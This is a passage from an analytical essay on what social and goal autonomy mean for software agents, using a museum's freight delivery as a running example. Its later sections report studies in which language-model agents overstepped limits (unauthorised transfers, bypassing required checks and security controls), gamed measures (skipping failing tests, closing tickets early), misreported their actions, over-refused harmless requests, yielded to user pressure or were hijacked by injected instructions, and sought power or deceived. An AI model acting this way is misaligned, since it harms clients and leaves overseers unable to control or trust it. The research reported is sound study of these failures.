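### A test based on behaviour

These accounts suggest testing what an agent does instead of looking for particular data structures inside it. The test below is based on the definitions and arguments above, but none of these researchers proposes it in this form.

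- An agent has social autonomy with respect to a client if its response to a job it could do depends on criteria that the client does not control, and if that response can settle whether, or on what terms, it takes the job.
- An agent has goal autonomy with respect to a client if more than one means is open to it, its choice among them responds to circumstances, and the client does not fix that choice.

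One could test for social autonomy by sending the same request several times while changing the agent's own situation. The price-list program quotes €440 for Friday when a lorry costs €400, and would quote €330 if the cost fell to €300. If the cost instead stays at €400 and A repeats an offer of €350 five times, the quote should stay at €440. A program that refuses at random fails the test because its answers vary without depending on any criterion.

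One could test for goal autonomy by keeping the request fixed and changing the circumstances, for example by checking whether the agent switches to a lorry if the railway cancels the train. If A then insists on a particular lorry and the agent has to comply, the agent has lost goal autonomy over that choice.

The table applies the test to five systems, with the museum as the client in each case.

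| System | Social autonomy | Goal autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in the picture store | No: it accepts any temperature the museum sets | No: it has one heater |
| Reactive robot that steers crates across the loading bay directly from its sensor readings | No: it carries whatever the staff load | Yes, to a small degree: it goes left or right around obstacles |
| Bidder with a reservation price, the lowest price it will accept | Yes: the museum does not set its costs or its minimum | No, if it carries out every job by the same procedure |
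| Policy learned by reinforcement | Only if requests are among its inputs, and refusals or counter-offers are among its actions | Yes, if it has learned to use different means in different conditions |
| BDI agent | Only if it has a goal filter or a plan for declining | Only if more than one plan is usable and the museum has not chosen for it |

The thermostat chooses between "on" and "off", but only "on" warms the room, so it has no choice about how to warm it. A thermostat that chose between a heat pump and a radiator according to the price of electricity would have a little goal autonomy.

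The entry for a learned policy is the hardest to judge, because a policy can look as if it is refusing. Goodrich and colleagues computed policies for a simulated robot that had to cross a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They calculated the policies from a known model, whereas a reinforcement learner would find one by trial and error, but both methods produce a move for each square. The robot earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move into a wall.

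In one version, the robot went in an unintended direction 60 per cent of the time, and its policy discounted future rewards by 10 per cent per step. It stayed near the start and never reached the goal in 50 trials of 40 steps. The goal was at least 32 moves away, so its 2 points were worth less than 0.08 at the start, too little to justify risking collisions in the narrow passages. In another version, the robot usually went where it intended, had 60 steps per trial, and discounted rewards by only 0.1 per cent per step, so the goal was worth up to about 1.94 at the start. It reached the goal in all 50 trials.

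The robot that stayed near the start did not refuse a job, because its policy has no way to respond to a client. It would have behaved the same way if nobody had wanted it to cross the grid. A designer could train a policy to refuse by giving it offers and letting it reply with "no" or a price. Such a policy could have social autonomy even if nobody could identify a belief or an intention in it.

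### Could any system pass if we described it generously?

People can describe almost anything as if it had goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. As Botelho and colleagues explain, someone who takes this stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, even though physical forces may completely determine what it does. For example, saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour quite well. If such a description were enough for autonomy, the thermostat would be autonomous.

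The test depends on what happens when the request or the circumstances change. However we describe the thermostat, it accepts every setting and has one way to heat the room. The museum chose the 20-degree limit and can change it by turning a dial, even if we say that the thermostat "refuses" to heat the room further.

Nowostawski and Purvis instead attribute the thermostat's low autonomy to its surroundings. They compare it with a bacterium, whose functions can be almost as simple but which is more autonomous because it lives in conditions it can't control or predict. A room's temperature responds almost entirely to the thermostat's own heater. By this account, a thermostat would be more autonomous in a draughty room, even though the museum would have just as much control over it.

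Describing a system by its apparent goals also leaves open some questions that the test can avoid. Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing on A" may not have been a goal of their block-stacking program, because it is true whenever the three blocks are correctly stacked. One could find out by putting a fourth block on A and seeing whether the program removes it. But we can see that the program adapts its moves to the starting arrangement without settling this question.

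Even some very simple systems have social autonomy. A website that sells no more than four tickets per customer will refuse an order for six, even if hundreds remain. The customer cannot change the limit, so the website has social autonomy with respect to the customer about the number of tickets. This claim covers only one matter and one client, and from it the customer can infer that insisting will not produce six tickets. It sounds excessive if "autonomous" is read as a compliment or as a description of the whole system. A more demanding standard could require the system to weigh several goals of its own, as Castelfranchi's conditions for full social autonomy do.

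### Is a hard-coded refusal the designer's?

One objection is that these systems refuse nothing themselves and only report decisions that somebody else has made, since the ticket limit belongs to the company that set it and the bidder's reservation price belongs to the freight firm. As with the courier's agent and its minimum fee, this shows that the bidder has no social autonomy from its firm, but not that A can overrule the bidder.

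The objection that a refusal belongs to the designer who wrote the rule behind it also applies to BDI agents, so it cannot show that autonomy requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers write a BDI agent's plans and can write the functions that filter its messages and select its plans. By the same reasoning, a BDI agent that declines a badly paid crate has not refused either. Reinforcement learning weakens the connection between designer and refusal, since nobody writes the individual responses, but somebody still chooses the rewards. Sanchis's random component weakens it further, but makes some refusals pointless.

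Fixed rules may not cover a request nobody foresaw. A bidder whose only rule is a minimum price would carry a stolen painting for €2,000. This is a reason to give agents richer criteria, and a BDI design is one way to do that.

### Will agreements hold without intentions?

Suppose the price-list program has accepted A's Saturday delivery for €275 and will make €25 from it. On Thursday, another customer offers €340 for a job that needs the same lorry and also costs €250. A program that compares only price and cost will accept both jobs and fail one of its clients.

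The firm could fix this with a calendar. When the program accepts a job, it marks the lorry as taken for that day and rejects any other request for it, whatever the price, until somebody removes the entry. The entry works like an intention, so one could call it an intention, but the program still has no explicit desires and does not deliberate about what to intend.

A penalty could also keep the program to its agreement, and the program would only need to include it in its calculation. If failing to deliver means paying A €100, switching to the new job would leave the program with 90 − 100 = −€10, compared with €25 from delivering A's crate. The penalty would not be enough if the new customer offered €400, because switching would then be worth 150 − 100 = €50 and the program would leave A's crate in Rome.

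Researchers on agent communication have debated a similar choice. *Speech acts, commitment and multi-agent communication* contrasts a "mentalistic" approach, which attributes beliefs and intentions to artificial agents, with a "social" one, which models the commitments they take on by communicating. In *Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1998) proposed moving from representing individual agents to representing their social interaction, partly to explain why agents from different suppliers could not communicate. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues write in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that one difficulty with the mentalistic approach is the lack of a general way to attribute mental states to agents.

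Similarly, the museum cannot see whether a carrier's program intends to deliver, but it can check whether the crate has reached Turin by Saturday. On the social view, the program's acceptance creates a commitment to deliver, whatever goes on inside the program. This view departs from Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of a contract. It suits clients who deal with unfamiliar agents, provided that somebody records the commitments and can enforce them.

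Intentions are more useful when something goes wrong. If the reserved lorry breaks down, the calendar still shows a booking, and the program does not look for another vehicle. It could pay the penalty, but A would still have no crate. A BDI agent that keeps the delivery as its goal can look for another lorry. A learned policy might also handle breakdowns without explicit intentions if it had met enough of them in training, but it would still have to keep track of the result it owes and respond when its first method fails.

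### What a BDI design still adds

The convenience claim still holds despite these objections. If B is a BDI agent and A asks why it refused the Thursday lorry, B can retrieve its goal of keeping one lorry for the hospital and its belief that only one is available. B's firm can check both and, if the belief is out of date, correct it without changing the rest of the program.

Jason also labels each belief or goal it adopts from a message with the sender's identity. B can use the label to decide how much to trust a statement, or to find the goals it should drop when A cancels an order. A program without such records could still carry the crate, but it might have no way to determine whose cancellation should stop it.

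A learned policy's choices are harder to explain. The grid robot's policy assigns a move to each of 289 squares but does not record the reasons. To explain why the robot stayed near the start, Goodrich and colleagues had to cite the rewards, the discount and the chance of a collision. If the rewards changed, they would have to recompute the policy. But a two-line bidder is even easier to inspect than a BDI agent. Explicit beliefs and goals become more useful as an agent has to handle more considerations.

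A designer can also add explanations to a program that lacks these structures. The observing component in Botelho and colleagues' experiment explained each move by the goal it achieved or the later move it made possible. But the component inferred the goals from completed runs, so its explanations could include goals that played no part in choosing the moves, and "nothing on A" may be one of them.

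A BDI agent's explanation can instead draw on the data the agent used to choose, although that data may not give the whole reason. Suppose B reports that it chose rail because a train had space and the crate had to arrive by Friday. A plane might also have had space and met the deadline, and B may have chosen rail only because it came first in the plan library.

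## Do language-model agents have social and goal autonomy?

Suppose the freight firm rebuilds B around a large language model and gives it written instructions, tools for booking trains and dispatching lorries, and a mailbox for A's requests. B can now handle requests in almost any wording, and it might send the crate through Milan even if nobody wrote a plan for that route. Under the behavioural test, B has social autonomy if criteria that A doesn't control can determine whether it takes the job, and goal autonomy if it chooses among several ways of doing the job as circumstances change.

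### Are these systems agents in the older sense?

Multi-agent researchers disagree about how much of their theory already describes language-model agents. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is a new name for intelligent agents, which still need autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Botti accepts that the engineering has advanced, because a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, while a hard-coded BDI agent can use only the plans in its library. But he thinks developers who treat the idea as new will overlook decades of work on negotiation, trust and coordination, and repeat old mistakes.

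In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) accept that language-model agents are reactive and proactive, but deny that they are natively social. The co-authors include Michael Wooldridge, who helped write the four-part definition of an agent, and Michael Luck, who helped develop SMART. A social agent can work out what other agents want, negotiate with them and enlist their help. Developers mostly train language models one at a time to answer users' requests, then make them cooperate through prompts or an orchestrator, a program that assigns the work. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey that attributes 37 per cent of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between the agents. They also cite tests in which models misjudged what others believe or intend, though most of those tests were done in 2023 and 2024 on much older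 models.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe many supposed multi-agent systems as "sophisticated distributed LLM applications". Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. A programming system can contain a planner, an executor and a reviewer, but none of them has an objective that it could pursue against the others, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. Similarly, if B consisted of one model that planned routes, another that booked them and a third that checked the bookings, A would be dealing with one contractor. B as a whole might be able to refuse A's orders, but the booking model could not refuse the planner's.

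In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) compare current systems with ten ideas from multi-agent research. They find no models of trust and no negotiation over goals, actions or resources. They describe beliefs, desires and intentions as "not explicit" and communication as ad hoc. They propose starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for particular parts. The agent would keep the goal and check the result, while the model handled the practical details of a complex action. They prefer an agent that stops and asks to one that always produces a result, because other agents may build on a bad result for many steps before anyone notices it.

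These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Botti asks which concept the systems fall under, while La Malfa and colleagues ask how well the systems satisfy it. Neither answer settles whether B can refuse a crate. Social ability, the skill of dealing with others, is different from social autonomy. The price-list program had social autonomy but almost no social ability, whereas a language model could discuss A's exhibition at length and still accept every job it was offered. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an agent is social if it acts in relation to roles, norms and expectations, and that communicating in natural language is not enough.

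Some philosophers have set a higher standard for agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argued that what an agent does must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that adding memory and tools might change this. By their standard, it would matter whether B avoids a depot because of its own record of damaged crates or because it was instructed to, even though A would get the same answer either way.

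### Do language-model agents know when to stop?

Instead of simply doing what A requests, B can ask for clarification ("Which of your two crates?"), refuse ("We do not carry panel paintings") or propose a different goal ("We could deliver on Saturday"). Asking for clarification does not by itself show social autonomy, because B may still have to move whichever crate A names. A refusal shows social autonomy if the reason for it is outside A's control, and a counter-proposal does if A cannot simply overrule it.

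The largest set of results here combines two of these responses, refusing and asking for clarification. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise when they should not act. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should complete one task, and should refuse or ask in the other. In one example, an agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. In the version where it should stop, the year is 2024 in the file but 2025 in the official register.

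Liu and colleagues mainly counted the pairs in which an agent got both tasks right, because an agent that always acts or always refuses would get half the tasks right but never both in a pair. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, they checked which tools the agent had used, and a language model judged its final message. For purely informational tasks, they relied on the language model's judgment. They ran 17 models once on each task, in four harnesses, the programs that turn a model's text into actions.

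| Model | Acts when it should (%) | Stops when it should (%) | Gets both tasks right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Mean of all 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same combined score, but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have completed, while Claude stopped more often when it should have.

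For the three individual models, multiplying the first two scores almost gives the last one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the product is 59.2 per cent (0.905 × 0.654) and the actual score is 59.5 per cent. We would expect this if a model's success at a task were almost unrelated to whether it would recognise the faulty version of the same task. Liu and colleagues tested this directly and found only a weak relation, slightly negative on average. A firm therefore could not infer from B's successful deliveries that B would notice when a delivery should not go ahead.

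When agents should have stopped, they did so properly in 59.9 per cent of runs. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead and said nothing was wrong. In 17.8 per cent they did not act but did not clearly refuse or ask either, so the client might not learn of the problem. In the remaining 2.6 per cent they acted and then claimed to have held back. If B did this, it might put a panel painting on an aeroplane and tell the museum it had declined the flight.

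Agents made some of these mistakes even when the problem was visible to them. In tasks where the problem appeared only after work had begun, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Agents also refused about as often when an action would change something (63.0 per cent of responses, as counted by the judge) as when the task was only to report (62.0 per cent).

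These scores are only indirect evidence about social autonomy. The reasons for stopping in *AgentAbstain* include missing details, contradictory instructions, conflicting evidence, broken tools and unexpected risks. In most of these cases, the client would want the agent to stop. Models did best when they lacked a tool they needed, getting both tasks right in 67 per cent of pairs. But an agent that reports that it has no suitable tool has failed to find a plan, not refused a job it could do, just like the museum's planner when it reports that no train will reach Turin in time.

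Tests of harmful requests come closer, because the agent could do the job and the client wants it done. Liu and colleagues mention several benchmarks that measure whether agents refuse explicitly malicious goals. These benchmarks don't cover ordinary commercial reasons to decline, such as keeping a lorry free for the hospital. A researcher could test that by offering B the same well-specified crate on two days, with the hospital's booking in B's records on only one of them.

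### Asking too little and asking too late

A language-model agent can often fill a gap in a request with a plausible guess, so it can easily skip a question it should have asked. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. In their own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on pairs with a missing detail, at 69.4 per cent, and GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored highest on ambiguous requests, at 53.3 per cent.

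Agents may also keep going when the goal is plainly unreachable. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes tasks in which a user asks for something that does not exist, such as a product or data field. The agents could report the problem, message the user or stop, but they often filled in the wrong field, skipped the impossible step, invented a button that was not on the screen, or reported success too early. B would make a similar mistake if it learned that the gallery has no loading bay, entered the address of the building next door and reported that the delivery was arranged.

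Models also differ in when and how much they ask. *LHAW* (2026) contains 285 versions of long tasks from which the researchers removed some necessary information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models used widely different strategies for seeking clarification on these tasks. The paper also criticises earlier methods for deciding whether to ask, because they use a confidence threshold and assume that an answer is equally useful at any point. If B is unsure whether the crate may travel by train, the answer is much more useful before B books the lorry than after the lorry has reached Genoa.

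Users complain that agents ask either too many questions or too few. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They found 276 reports of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have carried on. These counts do not measure how often agents make each mistake, because an unwanted deletion gives someone more reason to write a post than an unnecessary question does.

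### Proposing a different goal

An agent can suggest an alternative instead of refusing a request, but *AgentAbstain* does not score this separately. Suppose a user wants a window seat on the next flight and only aisle seats are left. An agent that replies "Would an aisle seat do?" has offered a new goal for the user to accept or reject, but the benchmark would have to count the reply as a request for clarification or a refusal. Its scores therefore cannot show how often models find a better alternative, or whether the alternatives they propose serve anyone other than the user.

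Dignum and Dignum describe a case in which a counter-proposal is necessary. One agent books a flight and another books a hotel for the same trip. If there are no flights home on the last day, the flight agent may need to extend the stay, and the hotel agent may then have to change hotels. Dignum and Dignum say the agents should explain this to the user, ask permission, or both. They contrast this coordination with a language-model agent that is asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is unavailable, and books one with another person instead of trying a different day. Both cases are illustrations, and Dignum and Dignum do not measure how often such substitutions happen.

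The agent that booked the wrong person changed the goal without negotiating, as B would if it booked Saturday and reported that everything was arranged. A test of counter-proposals would need to distinguish suggesting a different goal from substituting one. A language model can word both equally politely, so the researcher would have to check what the agent had already booked when it sent the message.

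### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Experiments in which models haggle over prices are direct evidence of social autonomy only if the model is haggling with whoever delegated its goal. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than €400, and it talks a seller down from €430 to €380. The seller has not delegated anything to the agent. The agent is bargaining to achieve the user's goal, so it exercises goal autonomy when it chooses its offers. To exercise social autonomy with respect to the user, it would have to turn down the errand or ask for different terms, perhaps because no decent camera costs €400 or less.

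B's bargaining with A is different, because A is trying to delegate a goal to B. If B holds out for Saturday, it influences the terms on which it accepts A's job. But B does not necessarily negotiate with its own firm. The firm may have told B to accept any delivery that earns at least €25, and B can follow that instruction and still be free to refuse A.

Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which competing language-model agents divided a market between them and tacitly colluded without instructions to do so. This is evidence of goal autonomy because the agents chose their own strategy for pursuing a fixed objective, but it does not show that they would have questioned the objective itself. A researcher could test this by telling a seller's agent to maximise this month's profit, giving it evidence that doing so would drive away most of the firm's customers, and seeing whether it asked the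 firm to reconsider.

Lee and colleagues also cite work in which models changed their choices when they were unsure of them and other agents appeared very confident. A negotiating agent with this tendency could overpay a seller who merely sounded certain. Under its mandate, it still could not pay more than €400, but within that limit the seller would have more influence over the price than the user intended.

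### Whose refusal is it?

When a language model refuses a request, at least three parties may have contributed to the refusal. The developer trained the model, the freight firm wrote B's instructions and chose its tools, and A wrote the request. Autonomy is relative to another party, so the same refusal can show independence from A and obedience to the firm or the developer.

| Party | What it controls | Is B's refusal independent of this party? |
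|---|---|---|
| The museum | The request, the fee and any arguments it adds | Yes, if the museum's insistence cannot change the rule B applies |
| The freight firm | B's instructions, tools and permissions | Only if B refuses because of its training and the firm cannot override it |
| The model's developer | The model's training | No, if the refusal follows the developer's policy and the developer can retrain the model |

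Suppose A asks B to take a stolen painting out of the country. The firm's instructions do not mention stolen art, but B refuses because the developer trained the model not to help with crimes. B's refusal is independent of A. It may also be independent of the firm, if the firm could not get B to take the painting by rewriting its instructions. It is not independent of the developer. For the museum that owns the painting, the important fact is that B's refusal is independent of A.

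Training can therefore lead an agent to refuse requests for reasons its operator never thought of, but trained rules can apply inconsistently. Dignum and Dignum report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people and gave a standard explanation of why the request was inappropriate, but readily told one about tall people. They conclude that developers add such norms by hand and that the norms work only in a limited way. This is a 2025 example from one chatbot, but it illustrates a problem for clients, who may not be able to work out the rule from the refusals.

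Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as Liu and colleagues note, citing earlier benchmarks. B might decline to carry a Baroque painting of a beheading because the description sounds violent. B would be misapplying a policy, not showing independence from the developer, even though the developer did not want the refusal. B has no goal that carrying the painting would damage, and the developer can still retrain the model.

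An agent's independence from its client also depends on whether the client can persuade it to break a rule. An ordinary program might store A's message and the firm's minimum price in separate variables, only one of which A can change, but a language model receives both as text. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn of "hijacking", in which a malicious third party uses instructions to get an agent to reveal confidential information. If a message from A could make B ignore its firm's rules, B would have little social autonomy with respect to A, no matter how often it refused polite requests.

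An agent can also give way to pressure without an attack. Mittal and colleagues described "agreement bias" to 17 experienced users, and 15 said they had encountered it. An agent with this bias gives way to the user despite evidence against the user's view. The group was small, and most of the cases may have involved opinions rather than jobs. Still, the result suggests that researchers who test an agent by repeating the same request should also repeat it with growing insistence and no new information. If B quotes €440 for Friday and accepts €350 after the fourth complaint, A has more control over the terms than B's first answer suggested.

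Lee and colleagues would not attribute the refusal to B if B only carried out a fixed strategy. They say that trading programs on a financial exchange form a society of the firms that operate them, because the programs rigidly execute the firms' decisions. They think an autonomous agent may receive its goal from a user but must be the main decision-maker itself. This is a sensible way to decide whom to study, but a buyer still cannot overrule a trading program's refusal.

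### Choosing and revising plans

The case for goal autonomy is easier to make. Mitchell and colleagues compare systems by how much the model controls what the program does. In one design, the model only picks between two branches that a programmer wrote. In a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how to use them, and whether to continue. If B is a multi-step agent with tools for road, rail and air transport, the model largely chooses how to move the crate.

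Bădică and colleagues explain that some language models plan by writing a single sequence of subtasks, while others explore a tree of alternatives and go back when one fails. An agent can also revise a plan after an error message, criticism from a person or another agent, or a review of its own work. Some agents store skills or past experiences for later use, much as a BDI agent can add a successful route to its library.

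The task pairs in *AgentAbstain* give some evidence that models can carry out such plans. On average, the 17 models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed, many of which required a series of tool calls that built on earlier results. The pass rate is weaker evidence of the plans' quality because, for tasks that changed something, it records whether the agent took the necessary action, not whether it got there sensibly or efficiently.

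Users' complaints show that agents choose between means, and sometimes choose badly. One user described an agent that called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple text search would have been enough. Another found an agent planning a new email service although the system already had one. Neither user had specified the method. An agent with only one way to work could not have made these mistakes, so they are evidence of goal autonomy as well as poor judgement.

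Long tasks test whether an agent keeps track of its goal. In 2025, Dignum and Dignum described the agents of the time as fragile when a task required sustained reasoning or adaptation over a long period, with only rudimentary ways to monitor themselves. In the user complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4 to 20.7 per cent of all reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026. Complaints about agents that wasted resources, ran on without progress or stopped too early made up a growing share.

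Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models became better at following instructions, users gave them larger and more complex jobs, which created more chances to waste time and money. This is plausible, but a falling share of complaints about ignored instructions does not prove that models ignored instructions less often. If 30 of 100 complaints are about ignored instructions, and users then post another 50 about wasted computing time, the share falls from 30 to 20 per cent even though models follow instructions no better than before.

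A language model's written plan also constrains its actions less than a BDI agent's intention does. A BDI interpreter that adopts the rail plan takes its next step from that plan, but a language model can write "book the train, then tell the museum" and do something else at the next turn. Mittal and colleagues counted 763 reports of agents departing from the expected course of work, including departures from plans the user had approved. If A approves rail on Monday, it needs to know whether the plan will limit what B does on Wednesday or only describes what B would probably have done on Monday.

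Departing from a plan can be the right thing to do. If the train is cancelled, A wants B to find another. Only 35 reports concerned agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed, but such failures may be underreported, since a user who sees only the final result may not know that anything changed. The behavioural test would compare runs with and without a cancelled train. If an agent switches to a lorry equally often in both, it is not responding to the cancellation.

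### When agents exceed their authority

An agent that can choose its own plan can also go beyond the task it was given. Among 163,487 posts about agents, Mittal and colleagues found 4,367 that described at least one failure. These posts contained 6,623 separate reports. The table lists those most relevant to the limits a user had set.

| What the user reported | Reports | Share of all reports (%) |
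|---|---|---|
| Departed from the expected course or approved plan | 763 | 11.5 |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5 |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2 |
| Bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 | 1.3 |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8 |
| Gave other agents unnecessary work or excessive permissions | 42 | 0.6 |

These figures count complaints, so they don't measure how often agents exceed their authority. Reddit's users are not typical of all agent users, and people tend to post about unusual or damaging experiences. The language model that classified the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample of 95 posts. Mittal and colleagues also left out failures of ability, such as an agent being unable to solve a programming problem, so the reports concern how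 agents behaved while doing the work.

To learn how common the failures were, the researchers showed descriptions of them to 73 experienced users. Between 14 and 17 participants read about each kind of failure, and 5 of the 17 who read about bypassed security controls had experienced it. The frequency of Reddit complaints about a failure did not predict how many participants had encountered it. Participants thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so both the Reddit and participant counts may miss some of the worst cases.

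Agents in *AgentAbstain* also exceeded their authority in simulated environments, where the researchers could check what had happened. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool needed to verify them was missing, so they had not simply overlooked the requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. Three models attempted a transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account did not contain enough money.

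Users may object when an agent goes beyond what they authorised, even if the result is good. Mittal and colleagues cite research on "delegation regret", in which people often regretted using such an agent although they rated its output as successful. The visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni similarly judged a robot's tour separately from the robot's choices. Someone who looked only at the result would have missed the complaint in both cases.

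### Overhelp or another goal?

An agent that does more than the client asked may be overhelping, or it may be pursuing a goal the client does not have. The reports contain cases that seem to fit each description, and others that fit neither.

One user wanted an agent only to advise on a document, but the agent began to rewrite it. This looks like overhelp, because the user presumably wanted a better document and the agent took on a later part of that work without permission. B would make the same mistake if it arranged the unpacking when A had asked only for transport. An agent that departs from an approved plan but still aims at the requested result gives, or tries to give, critical help.

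Another user's firm measured its agent by how quickly it resolved customers' support tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. It pursued the goal the firm had given it instead of the one the firm meant. This does not show goal generation, because the firm chose the measure, and it cannot be overhelp, because customers got less than the firm wanted them to have. Similarly, when a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked the tests to be skipped.

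The $500 transfers are harder to classify. The agents may have been trying to complete the client's task and given too little weight to the missing approval. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this a conflict about roles, because the agents made a decision that belonged to someone else, whatever their purpose. We therefore can't tell which goal an agent was serving just from the fact that it broke a limit.

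A further experiment could help separate these explanations. B adopts A's goal only while A has it, so B should stop arranging the unpacking if A says that the museum has its own team. If B carries on, A has reason to suspect that B has another goal, or at least that B failed to update the old one. The firm with the support tickets could stop measuring speed. If the agent then left tickets open until customers confirmed the repair, measuring speed probably caused the earlier behaviour. An ordinary complaint on Reddit describes one run, so it rarely allows such a comparison.

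An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, so A would do better to look at the bookings. Mittal and colleagues counted 679 reports of agents misstating what they had done, for instance by claiming to have updated a file they had not touched. An agent that misreports its actions may also misreport its purpose. But a false report does not prove that the agent meant to hide something, because a model can also generate a plausible account of a step that never took place.

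Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents sought power or deceived others when their objectives conflicted with ethical norms they had been given. Such behaviour is more worrying than overhelp, and a client would be right to treat it differently. But the research shows how far an agent may go to achieve an objective, not where the objective came from. If the freight firm told B to win every contract in Turin, and B spread false rumours about a rival, the firm could not excuse itself by saying B had developed its own goal.

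### The model, the instructions and the program

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal when its firm switches to another model. In *AgentAbstain*, the share of pairs that models got right ranged from 33.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues report that newer models in the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly by stopping more often when they should, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at stopping. The Claude and Gemini models they tested also belong to different product tiers, as with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so release date may not explain all of the improvement in those families.

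Models that anyone can download completed about as many tasks as those available only through their developers, but they stopped correctly less often (53.1 per cent compared with 62.4 per cent). The two groups ran in different harnesses, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four models, so the difference here seems to have come mainly from the models.

Instructions also matter, but they are an unreliable way to control an agent. Dignum and Dignum imagine a user who twice asks an agent to book flights to a conference. The first time, the agent chooses a flight home after the last session. The second time, it chooses one on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. The user could prevent this by mentioning the closing session, but would have to think of every such condition in advance. Bădică and colleagues add that a model may give different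 responses to the same prompt. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues suggests that prompting alone is not enough to make models hold back when they should, and that developers often have to train them to do so.

The surrounding program can add checks that a model omits. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action when the agent lacks information, verification or authority. The program then makes the agent ask a question, carry out a limited check or hand the matter to someone else. Tomašev and colleagues also point to systems in which a person reviews delegated work at set points. Such a checkpoint narrows B's goal autonomy only where the museum has a reason to do so. B could still choose any train, but would need the registrar's approval before booking a flight.

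Other designs put a language model inside a BDI agent. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English. A language-inference model checks whether the conditions for each plan follow from the agent's beliefs, and a learned policy takes over if no plan fits. In ChatBDI, a language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions, while the BDI structure keeps them explicit. Either design would let B's firm see which goal the agent was pursuing, though the model could still misread A's message or choose a poor plan.

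Where the firm puts a rule can also affect B's social autonomy. Suppose the firm will not carry a crate to Turin for less than €275. If it writes this only in the model's instructions, A may be able to persuade the model to accept €240. If the booking tool rejects any price below €275, the model cannot take the job at €240 even if A persuades it. The model is no better at refusing, but B, which includes the booking tool, now has a minimum price that A cannot argue down.
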